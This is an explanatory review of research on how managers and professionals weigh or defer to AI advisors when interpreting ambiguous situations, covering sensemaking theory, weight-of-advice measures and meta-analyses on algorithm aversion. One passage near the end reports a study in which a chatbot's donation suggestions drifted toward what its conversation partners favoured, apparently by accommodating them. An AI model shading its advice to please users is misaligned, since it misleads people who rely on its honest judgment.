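# How organizations come to defer to AI advisors on interpretive judgments

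## What interpretive judgments are and how AI came to advise on them

People in organizations often have to decide what a situation is before they can decide what to do about it. An interpretive judgment is a judgment about what an ambiguous situation is or means, made when several readings fit the facts and there is no way yet to check which is correct. Managers, officials and professionals have long taken such questions to colleagues, lawyers and consultants. They have also taken them to AI since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on text that reply in fluent prose) came into wide use. An AI advisor is an AI system that offers a reading or recommendation while a human keeps the formal power to decide. Research on how people use advice, and on how they make sense of confusing events, is relevant to whether that human weighs the AI's reading or simply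 adopts it.

Suppose a company that builds pumps buys its castings from a single supplier, and the supplier misses three deliveries in a row. The supplier may be too short of cash to pay for metal. It may be holding back goods to gain leverage before a price negotiation. Or it may have had a furnace break down, in which case deliveries will be normal again next month. Each explanation fits the missed dates but calls for a different response. A buyer who believes the supplier is short of cash lines up a second source, and perhaps pays in advance to keep the castings coming. A buyer who suspects a bargaining tactic enforces the penalty clause, and one who thinks a furnace failed waits. If the buyer misjudges the situation, penalties can bankrupt a supplier that was only short of cash, while advance payment rewards one that was holding back goods.

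The same company faces easier questions about the same supplier. One is how many days late the next shipment will be. This is an estimate of a quantity, and anyone can measure the error once the shipment arrives. Another is which of two backup foundries should get an order when both have given quotes. This is a choice among known options; people may disagree about how much price should count against quality, but they know what they are comparing. Deciding what the missed deliveries mean is harder because nobody provides a list of candidate answers. Someone has to think of them, and may never think of some, such as that the supplier has found a customer who pays better. The company also has to interpret the missed deliveries before it can answer the other two questions, because a forecast of the next delay depends on whether the supplier is broke or bluffing, and only some interpretations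 call for a backup foundry.

### How people settle on a reading

Sensemaking is the process by which people build a plausible account of an unclear situation so that they can act. The idea is most closely associated with Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist at the University of Michigan. His book *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of the process, including that it works from "extracted cues" and that plausibility drives it more than accuracy does. According to a review by Maitlis and Christianson (2014), sensemaking begins when events are new, ambiguous or confusing, or otherwise violate people's expectations.

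A cue is a detail that someone notices and treats as a sign of what is going on, such as the supplier's third missed date or its sales director's failure to return calls. A frame is a mental structure that tells people which facts matter in a situation and how they fit together. In *Data-Frame Theory*, which the psychologist Gary Klein introduced with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. A buyer who already suspects financial distress will think the silent sales director is hiding bad news, while one who suspects a bargaining tactic will interpret the silence as pressure. The frame also determines what each buyer looks up next, with the first checking a credit report and the second checking when the contract comes up for renewal.

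Finally, people will act on an account only if it is plausible. A plausible account is coherent and fits the cues they have noticed, but it may still be wrong. Sally Maitlis, an organizational scholar at Oxford, told Daniel Butcher of the Academy of Management that people in ambiguous situations need such accounts to keep acting. She warned that the first plausible account lowers anxiety, and leaders then become less receptive to information that should change their minds.

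The classic case is the forest fire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949, which Weick (1993) reanalyzed in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*. A crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed expecting a "10:00 fire", one they could surround and isolate by ten the next morning. The flames on the south slope looked too intense for this frame, but other cues seemed to support it. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had taken time to eat, and one of the men was photographing the blaze. Then Dodge saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was 200 yards ahead, moving toward them. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. With the flames gaining, he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it had burned, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a crack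 in the ridge.

Weick argues that the crew's frame had unexpectedly stopped working and they had no other to replace it, so they were not choosing badly among strategies. Until people in that position have some sense of what they are facing, he writes, "there is nothing to decide". Weick worked from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean interviewed the two surviving crewmen nearly thirty years after the event. Physical traces, official records and mathematical models of the fire support the sequence of events fairly well, but the dead men's minute-by-minute beliefs are inferred, which limits what the case can prove.

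Even hindsight may not show whether an interpretation was right, because acting on it can change the situation. *Making Sense of Sensemaking in Organization Studies* (Brown, Colville and Pye, 2015) distinguishes ambiguity from equivocality. Under ambiguity, there is a fact that action can help people find, as when the pump maker sends someone to the foundry to look at the furnace. Under equivocality, action shapes what is going on. If the pump maker fears that the foundry will go bankrupt and moves half its orders elsewhere, the lost revenue may bankrupt the foundry, and the interpretation will look as if it had been correct from the start. Maitlis gave Butcher a larger example from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials' early categories for the virus (flu-like, airborne, containable) guided decisions on lockdowns, masks and testing, and those decisions then changed where the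 virus spread and where anyone could detect it.

Sensemaking scholars also disagree on whether the process happens mainly inside people's heads or between people, and on whether it is continuous or starts only when something puzzling happens, according to Brown and colleagues. Members of a team may not end up with the same account, either. Some researchers assume that they do, while others find as much discrepancy as agreement. This matters in practice for an organization with a late supplier, since purchasing may be preparing for a bankruptcy while finance prepares for a negotiation.

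### Why advice research and sensemaking research rarely meet

Research on advice began with a much simpler problem than interpretive judgment. Its standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, in which a person (the judge) gives a first answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. A typical judge might estimate the distance between two cities, see a stranger's estimate and revise their own. Researchers measure the advice's influence as the share of the gap between the two estimates that the judge closes. They usually trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, but interest in advice is older. *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (2007), a thesis on advice in marketing, dates the separate literature on advice to the 1980s.

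This design is precise, and it has dominated. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, gathered 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020 in management and psychology. About 82% used laboratory experiments and only 22% used field data (a few did both). When the reviewers sorted the articles statistically, 121 fell into an experimental stream and 22 into an organizational one, and the two streams differ in nearly everything:

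| | Experimental stream | Organizational stream |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Students and laypeople | Managers, chief executives, top teams |
| Typical task | Numerical estimates, multiple choice | Strategy, products, innovation |
| Who advises | Anonymous strangers | People the decision maker usually knows |
| Time taken | Minutes | Often months |
| Main question | How far people use advice | When and from whom they seek it |
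| Method | Answer, advice, revised answer | Surveys, interviews, archives, recall |

The reviewers left out applied research on medical, legal, financial and educational advice, so the count probably understates what is known about working professionals. Still, the imbalance has a reason. Experimenters need a benchmark to judge whether people used advice well, and a benchmark is easiest to find when the question has a correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. The method therefore tends to exclude interpretive judgments, such as what three missed deliveries mean, before a study begins.

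Sensemaking research is even further removed from the laboratory than the organizational stream of advice research. As Brown and colleagues note, it deals overwhelmingly with real people in concrete situations, and it relies on meetings, transcripts, inquiry reports and stories. Researchers can use these sources to study how a group concludes that "the supplier is in trouble". They cannot measure how far one advisor moved the group, because no second group faced the same events without the advisor, just as there was no other crew at Mann Gulch. This leaves a gap in research on how strongly an AI's interpretation influences an organization's own, because the experimenters who can measure an advisor's influence do not study the kind of judgment that field researchers do.

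That gap remained when AI advice arrived. In 2024 Baines, Dalal and colleagues wrote in *Advice from artificial intelligence* that organizational research had paid too little attention to algorithms and AI, and seldom discussed how AI influences employees' thinking.

### How AI moved from figures to readings

Baines and colleagues also define advisory AI as AI that gives input and leaves the decision to a human. They would call software "performative" if it sent the foundry a penalty notice by itself. Software that sent the notice unless a manager stopped it would fall between the two. A system counts as an advisor only if it gives the buyer an interpretation of the late deliveries and leaves the buyer to decide how to respond.

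Advisory software is decades old, but most of it has dealt with quantities and fixed options. A decision support system might forecast demand, and a robo-advisor proposes an investment portfolio, but in both cases somebody has already decided what the problem is. A language model can take a few paragraphs of description, or a folder of emails, and return a written account of what is probably going on, which facts support that reading, and what to do. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, describe summarizing, synthesizing and grouping material into themes as interpretive work that knowledge workers used to do themselves. Even summarizing means selecting some cues and dropping others. Guan and Rieh argue that someone who reads a finished synthesis mostly judges whether it sounds plausible, and may not see how the system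 weighed conflicting evidence or what it excluded. Theirs is a position paper without measurements, but the concern follows quite directly from Weick, because if people judge accounts by plausibility anyway, a machine that produces plausible accounts on request will often meet their standard.

People in responsible jobs now say openly that they ask AI for advice. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. His questions included "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (Danh 2025, *AI in government?*). With the second question, he was asking for a rival interpretation. Company boards also use AI to summarize their papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy, according to Birchall (2026) in *Bots in the boardroom*. Perozzo, Jensen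 and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-mediated Sensemaking*, studied staff at an IT consultancy who went back and forth with chatbots on tasks that were more or less open to interpretation. What employees assumed about the chatbot's behavior affected how they used it.

These cases establish that the practice exists in government, boardrooms and ordinary professional work, but not how common it is. General adoption figures are of little help. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director writing in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), cites a figure of 88% of organizations using AI in at least one business function in 2025, but a company that uses AI only to sort invoices would count toward it. She argues that AI has begun to shape the questions leaders ask as well as the answers they get. This is a reasonable argument about where things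 are heading, but the 88% figure doesn't support it.

### Reliance and deference

A person can ask an AI what a situation means without deferring to it. Reliance is any use of an advisor's input in reaching a judgment, and it can be sensible. Deference is adopting the advisor's judgment in place of one's own without weighing the reasons for it. Two buyers at the pump company might ask the same chatbot the same question, get the answer "financial distress" with reasons, and place orders with a backup foundry. Before ordering, one checks a credit report and calls another of the supplier's customers, while the other only reads the answer. Their decisions are identical, so a record of decisions would not show which of them deferred.

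Jill Yahnite, a part-time sales leader for small and midsize companies, describes what looks like the less careful kind of use. In Yahnite (2026), *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, the chief executive of a $2 million company comes to a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation for ZoomInfo, a sales-prospecting platform. Yahnite preferred a rival, Apollo, because it better fit the firm's budget and needs. This seemed to be a choice among known options, but she says the chatbot had overlooked the company's situation. Yahnite has a stake in the matter, since she sells the kind of advice that chatbots now give away. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026) is even weaker evidence, an anecdote about a boss whose chats came to light through shared accounts.

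Deferring to an advisor can be the right choice. At Mann Gulch, all but two of the men who ran for the ridge against Dodge's order died, and the Forest Service's board of review believed the 13 would have lived had they followed him into the burned patch. They could not follow his reasoning, and there was no time to explain it, but he had seen the fire cross the gulch and they had not. An AI advisor often knows less than its user. It works from the description and documents the user provides, while the user knows things about the supplier that are not in the prompt. Whether deferring makes sense depends largely on who knows more about the situation, and with interpretive judgments that can be hard to tell.

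It gets harder inside an organization, because people pass their interpretations on to colleagues. Guan and Rieh point out that colleagues normally trust one another's work because of reputation and expertise, and that this trust has a weaker basis when they can't tell whether someone used AI to help with an analysis or to replace it. A purchasing manager who tells the finance director that the foundry is failing may be relying on a week of her own inquiries or on one paragraph from a chatbot. The finance director, who has trusted her for years, will probably treat the two alike.

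## How researchers measure the influence of advice

In the judge-advisor system, researchers record a person's answer before giving advice because the final answer alone reveals little about the advisor's influence. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a person whose final prediction is close to a computer model's may have been influenced by the model or may have had a similar prediction from the start.

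In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) had 83 German students play meteorologists. On each trial, a student saw up to five imperfect measurements of a city's annual rainfall, typed an estimate between 1 and 5,000 millimeters, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After 72 cities, the student went through them all again. This time the screen also showed a colleague's estimate and how many weather stations it came from, and the student typed a final estimate. The students knew the colleague was a computer simulation. It averaged its own set of measurements. The most accurate students earned a bonus of up to €3.

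The share of the gap that the student closes is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a student's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 120, the weight of advice is 20/60, or 0.33. A student who keeps the first estimate scores 0, one who adopts the advice scores 1, and one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5.

### Where the ratio gives trouble

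When the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Schultze and Chen dropped four such trials out of nearly 6,000. Advice close to the first answer is a bigger problem, because small changes then produce extreme weights. If the advice had been 102, a student who moved from 100 to 105 would have a weight of 2.5, and one who moved from 100 to 97 would have a weight of −1.5. Researchers therefore usually set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

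Trimming negative scores to zero makes someone who moved away from the advice look like someone who ignored it. It also raises the average. If people's final answers vary randomly around their first ones, the positive and negative scores roughly cancel, but they no longer do once the negative scores become zeros. Schultze and Chen wanted to know whether people follow worthless advice, so in that study they trimmed at −1 instead of 0.

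The way researchers combine trials can matter even more. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, gave 69 people numerical advice on city-management forecasts, labeled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging the ratios gave the company's AI a weight of 0.38 and the human expert 0.44. Fitting one weight per source to all the rounds together reversed the order, with 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the human expert. The fitted version counts each round by the square of the gap between the advice and the first forecast, so a gap of 40 counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 10. The difference between 0.38 and 0.44 was also small enough to be chance. A modest difference between two advisors in a study like this is probably not convincing unless it appears in both calculations.

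Choices between two options need a different procedure, since a person can only stay or switch. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first choice. A trial run with ten students had shown that nobody changed their mind after the advisor agreed with them.

### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this work, combined 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. It found that people moved 39% of the way toward the advice on average. Information about the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the low and neutral conditions did not differ, although one of their statistical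 models found a modest difference. Age, gender and a country's individualism had no detectable effect.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights were missing from the published record, and most of the included studies had trimmed negative scores to zero. The data also cover a narrow kind of advice. In 111 of the 129 samples, the judge dealt with the advisor through a computer, and the analysis left out choices between qualitatively different options.

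### How far they should move

Whether 39% is too little depends on how good the advice is. Suppose that the judge's and the advisor's errors each average out to zero over many questions, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. Let s_j be the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors and s_a the spread of the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's, and its average square is:

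(1 − w)²·s_j² + w²·s_a²

A larger w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when (1 − w)·s_j² equals w·s_a², which gives the best weight:

w = s_j² / (s_j² + s_a²)

If the judge's estimates have a spread of 20 and the advisor's have a spread of 10, the ideal weight on the advice is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. When the spreads are equal, the weight is 0.5, the usual benchmark in advice experiments. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive this weight for a judge and one advisor in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Forecasters have used the same approach since Bates and Granger (1969), according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

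In practice the judge has to guess the two spreads. Bednarik and Schultze give formulas for what happens when she guesses wrong, which produce the following results for spreads of 20 and 10. The fourth row is for a judge who thinks the advisor's squared error is three quarters of her own when it is really one quarter.

| What the judge does | Weight on the advice | Spread of final errors |
|---|---|---|
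| Keeps her own answer | 0 | 20.0 |
| Moves as far as the average person in the meta-analysis | 0.39 | 12.8 |
| Splits the difference | 0.50 | 11.2 |
| Weights by quality but overrates herself | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| Copies the advisor | 1 | 10.0 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.80 | 8.9 |

When the advisor is clearly better, this judge loses little accuracy by copying the advice, and less than she would by giving it too little weight. But if she is wrong about which of them is better, and her spread is really 10 and the advisor's is 20, copying leaves her with a spread of 20 when she could have had 8.9.

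Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants and one's own first answer too much. Most experimenters have to estimate the best weight, but Schultze and Chen could set it by choosing how many measurements each student and the advising colleague received. When both had the same number, the best weight was 0.50 and the students gave 0.44. When only the colleague had any, the best weight was 1 and the students gave 0.89. They also gave a weight of 0.08 to a colleague they knew was guessing at random, whose advice they should have ignored.

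Psychologists disagree about why people discount advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not the advisor's. Another is that they think they are better than others. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested both and found neither sufficient. Its participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even with identical feedback about past accuracy. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting, arguing that people bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well outside it, where trusting too readily can have serious consequences. This seems plausible for a stranger's advice about a supplier, but is harder to apply to a rainfall estimate from a colleague with the same number of weather stations.

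### When the judge and the advisor make the same mistakes

The derivation assumed unrelated errors, which is doubtful if a buyer and a chatbot have read the same emails. Let r be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together in proportion. The average squared error gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)·r·s_j·s_a, and the best weight becomes:

w = (s_j² − r·s_j·s_a) / (s_j² + s_a² − 2r·s_j·s_a)

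With spreads of 20 and 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a weight of (400 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 1. The judge should copy the advisor, because mixing in her own answer would not improve on the advice. This happens whenever r equals s_a/s_j. If r is higher, the weight is above 1, meaning the best estimate lies past the advice, on the far side from the judge's own answer. Few people would act on that, because people know these quantities only roughly.

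If the spreads are equal, the best weight stays at 0.5 for any correlation below 1, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts the average squared error by only 5%.

How much a human adds therefore depends on how large her errors are and how much they differ from the AI's. A buyer who has read only what she pasted into the chatbot may add nothing to its answer. If she also calls another of the foundry's customers, she has evidence the chatbot lacks, and her view can be worth including even if she is less accurate overall.

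### What an average weight hides

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that people move about a third of the way toward the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and copies it on the other 30% also averages 0.3, without ever combining two answers. This is plausible, since the individual weights that Soll and Larrick (2009) plotted peaked at 0, 0.5 and 1. Bednarik and Schultze report that judges in those experiments picked one of the two answers close to half the time and split the difference about a fifth of the time.

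Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, treat advice-taking as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move toward it. They found that refusals greatly lower the average weight given to advice, so a low average can come from people who never considered moving.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this two-step model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. But the mix varied a lot between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

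Love and colleagues found steadier behavior with machine advice. In each of about a hundred rounds, their 89 participants judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a computer's recommendation, answered again and then learned the correct answer. A constant weight on the advice best described 77 of the participants in at least one of the two main phases, and 36 in both. The scores peaked at 0 and 1 only after trimming. Participants answered by moving a slider with a mouse, so someone who meant to copy the machine often landed slightly past its recommendation, and trimming changed those scores to exactly 1.

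This doesn't overturn the earlier result. In Love and colleagues' data, 26% of the scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Under 5% did in Soll and Larrick's data, too few to create the peaks they found. Love and colleagues suggest that repeating one judgment with constant feedback lets people settle on a stable policy. Judging why a supplier is late is more like the older experiments, because the questions differ and feedback is slow or never comes. It therefore seems safer to expect a mixture of ignoring advice and copying it.

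The same average weight can reflect different patterns of influence, and the difference matters a good deal to an organization. Suppose ten buyers ask the same AI about ten suppliers, and the average weight they give its advice is 0.4. All ten may have adjusted their views a little, or four may have adopted the AI's answer outright while six ignored it. In the second case, any error the AI makes consistently has carried over in full to four decisions. Even a weight of 1 doesn't prove deference, because a buyer may adopt an answer after checking the reasons for it.

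### Influence outside the ratio

Advice can also affect people without changing their answers. According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, advice with zero weight can still raise confidence, particularly when it is close to what the person already thought. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore argues that researchers should measure changes in the probabilities people give to all possible answers, as well as changes in their best guess. For example, a buyer who is fairly sure the foundry is short of cash, and then hears the same from a chatbot, may stop looking for other explanations, but her weight of advice is undefined because the advice matches her initial view.

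Advice on one question can also affect people's first answers to later questions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked 189 students to estimate distances between European capitals. Students who received advice finished with errors 28 percentage points smaller than those who did not. Only about 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice on the question at hand. The other 23 or so, roughly 83% of the benefit, came from better first answers, because earlier advice had taught students which distances were plausible. The exact share is uncertain, since errors in the group without advice varied enormously. Similarly, after a buyer has spent months asking a chatbot about suppliers, its earlier advice may shape the buyer's first reading of a new case, and a low weight of advice would then understate the chatbot's influence.

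### Measuring a shift between readings

The ratio can be adapted to the case of the late castings if the buyer states her reading as a probability. Suppose she puts the chance that the supplier is short of cash at 0.30, the AI puts it at 0.80, and she settles on 0.60. Her weight of advice is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 0.6. Nobody can tell whether that weight was too high, because the best weight depends on how widely her errors and the AI's errors are spread, and neither has a scored record of past readings from which to estimate those spreads.

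The weight also measures the AI's influence only over the readings being considered, which may not include the correct one. Suppose she had split the remaining 0.70 between a bargaining tactic (0.40) and a broken furnace (0.30), the AI gave each of these 0.10, and she ended at 0.22 and 0.18. The weight is 0.6 for all three readings. But if the foundry is late because it has found a customer who pays better, all three are wrong, and the weight describes only how she shifted probability among them.

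If the AI does raise the fourth reading, the buyer has no first probability to compare with her last one. A researcher could enter a zero, but that would treat a possibility the buyer had never thought of as one she had ruled out. The AI can also lead her to consider fewer explanations. If its answer discusses only cash and bargaining, she may forget about the furnace while the probability she gives the cash reading stays at 0.6. To detect either effect, an experimenter would have to ask her to list the possible explanations before and after she sees the AI's answer.

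## Whether people give machine advice more weight than human advice

Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight for that reason. Well-known experiments found aversion in 2015 and appreciation in 2019, and researchers have since argued about which is more typical. Later work has resolved a good part of the dispute. People seem to have no fixed attitude toward machine advice. They follow it readily on some tasks and resist it on others, and their response depends heavily on which human the machine is compared with. It is less clear how well people's opinions of an AI advisor predict their decisions, or whether the findings apply to interpretive judgments.

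### The experiments that started the argument

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do given their application data. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out, while others saw a human's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's (in most of the studies, their own). The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

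Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that participants moved further toward advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In the study, which used the judge-advisor system, participants first estimated a person's weight from a photograph, or forecast a song's place in the charts or how attracted one person would be to another. They then saw a number attributed to either an algorithm or other people, and gave a final answer. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result, those researchers expected the opposite.

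The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. It also weakened among people working in US national security who make forecasts regularly. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an experiment on dishonesty, says in its literature review that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field.

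The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no such experience. Participants in the 2015 paper also usually chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, and in the 2019 paper Logg and colleagues found less appreciation of algorithms in that comparison. Someone could easily prefer an unfamiliar algorithm's estimate to a stranger's and still prefer her own to that of an algorithm she has seen make mistakes.

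These results suggest opposing effects on a buyer who asks a chatbot why the foundry is late. Her own view of the supplier should make her less willing to adopt the chatbot's. But she may not learn for months, if ever, whether the chatbot was right, so she will have few chances to lose confidence in it.

### What 163 studies have in common

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, tried to explain the mixed results. Qin, Lu and colleagues predicted that people would favor AI only when it seems more capable than people at the task and attention to someone's individual circumstances seems unnecessary. They pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

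The results fit the prediction. People favored AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and favored humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). The statistic d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If we randomly picked one person who rated an AI and another who rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time where both conditions held, and the human would get it about 64% of the time elsewhere.

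The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated how capable AI seemed at each one and how much it called for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. MIT Sloan also lists predicting a product's sales among the tasks for which people prefer AI.

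The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. After the removal of eight outliers, the averages were as follows, with positive numbers favoring AI:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than people | −0.47 | −0.36 |

On average, therefore, people do not favor even a capable AI when they want personal treatment. But individual studies vary a lot around these averages. For a new study in the one condition where people favor AI on average, the researchers' 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a mild preference for humans would not be surprising even there. The researchers also grouped tasks by how much logical reasoning or emotion they involved, but none of these groupings reliably predicted when people would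 favor AI.

It is hard to say which cell the late castings belong in. Lu told MIT that people want others to see them as distinct, and that they doubt a machine can grasp their personal situation. This explains why a patient wants a human doctor. A buyer isn't asking to be seen as distinct, although she may well feel that a chatbot can't understand this particular foundry. Buyers probably also differ on whether AI seems more capable than a colleague at explaining a supplier's behavior.

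The meta-analysis also includes no articles later than 2022, so it covers reactions to robots, scoring systems and forecasting models, but hardly any to chatbots like ChatGPT. Many of the studies asked job applicants, patients, customers or news readers how they felt about a machine that would assess or serve them. Managers are in a different position because they receive a machine's advice and still make the decision themselves.

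Attitudes toward AI may have changed since. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that consumers' resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

### Rating an advisor and acting on its advice

Whether people prefer human or machine advice in a study could depend on whether they have to do anything with it. Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman examined this in a meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, part of the American Marketing Association's *Generative AI* special issue. They compared decision makers, who must accept or reject advice, with bystanders, who evaluate it without using it. Decision makers preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference.

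The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but are more likely to adopt the human's. This preference for humans shrinks when the decision feels psychologically distant, for example because it has little personal relevance. If that holds inside companies, an executive impressed by an AI's analysis in a demonstration may be more hesitant when she has to sign the penalty notice to the foundry. A manager whose department will not bear the consequences might hesitate less.

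The largest of these meta-analyses, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It combined 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. The average correlation was −0.19 for customers' evaluations of the agent and −0.22 for their intentions toward it, with negative values favoring humans. For actual behavior, such as choosing the agent or buying from the firm, the averages were between −0.04 and −0.01, and none differed significantly from zero. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be skeptical of a machine and still end up buying from it much as they would from a person.

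Jin and colleagues find a preference for humans among people who act, while Gelbrich and colleagues find it mainly in what people say. Both findings could hold if many "decision makers" in experiments only state what they would do in a hypothetical case. Gelbrich and colleagues would count such statements as intentions, and they find that intentions favor humans. The results may also differ because their analysis includes behavior other than taking advice, such as ordering coffee from a robot. Their finding of no difference in behavior rests on only 92 of the 943 results and does not rule out a small preference either way.

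In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and decisions in the same people. They asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. One group first discussed the choice by text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a second discussed it with another participant, and a third decided without advice. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of advisor they had, and carried out the winner's decision with real money. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

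Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the humans on trustworthiness and on how convincing and how good its advice was. However, average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice. The data were about five times as likely if AI and human advice had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed, which is moderate evidence of no difference. The ratio was only 2.4 for the comparison between AI advice and no advice, so a modest effect of the AI remains possible.

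The high ratings may have had little to do with a preference for machines. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the humans 65, and it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. The human advisors were strangers recruited online, and many put in little effort, so a colleague who knows the foundry would compare better with the AI.

The equal donations also have a fairly simple explanation, which is that the AI and human advisors recommended nearly the same amount. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who trusted the AI more had no reason to donate a different amount. But when the researchers asked the AI the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues think its suggestions came to resemble the humans' because it accommodated the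 person it was talking to.

Other experiments on moral choices, which mostly used one-way advice, have produced conflicting results. According to Maier and colleagues, Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human.

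High trust in an AI is therefore weak evidence that it has changed anyone's decision, and so are executives' statements about how much they trust AI. If Gelbrich and colleagues are right about customers, low trust is also weak evidence that people will ignore the AI.

### Which human the machine is up against

A preference for AI over "humans" can mean preferring it to a fellow student, a recognized expert or oneself. An experiment at the University of Osaka compared ChatGPT with fellow students and experts on the same task. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave students 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2 (an early language model) and some begun by a person and finished by the model. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or a fellow student, and then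 answered again. Their bonus depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer.

In the main experiment, with 87 students, the average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students. The two sources were almost equally accurate, missing the true percentage by about 28 points on average, and the students' own first answers missed by about 29. With accuracy this similar, the formula for the best weight implies moving roughly halfway toward the advice in both groups. The students came fairly close to that with ChatGPT but fell well short of it with their peers. Most of the gap between the two weights therefore seems to come from underrating other people, and only a little from overrating the machine.

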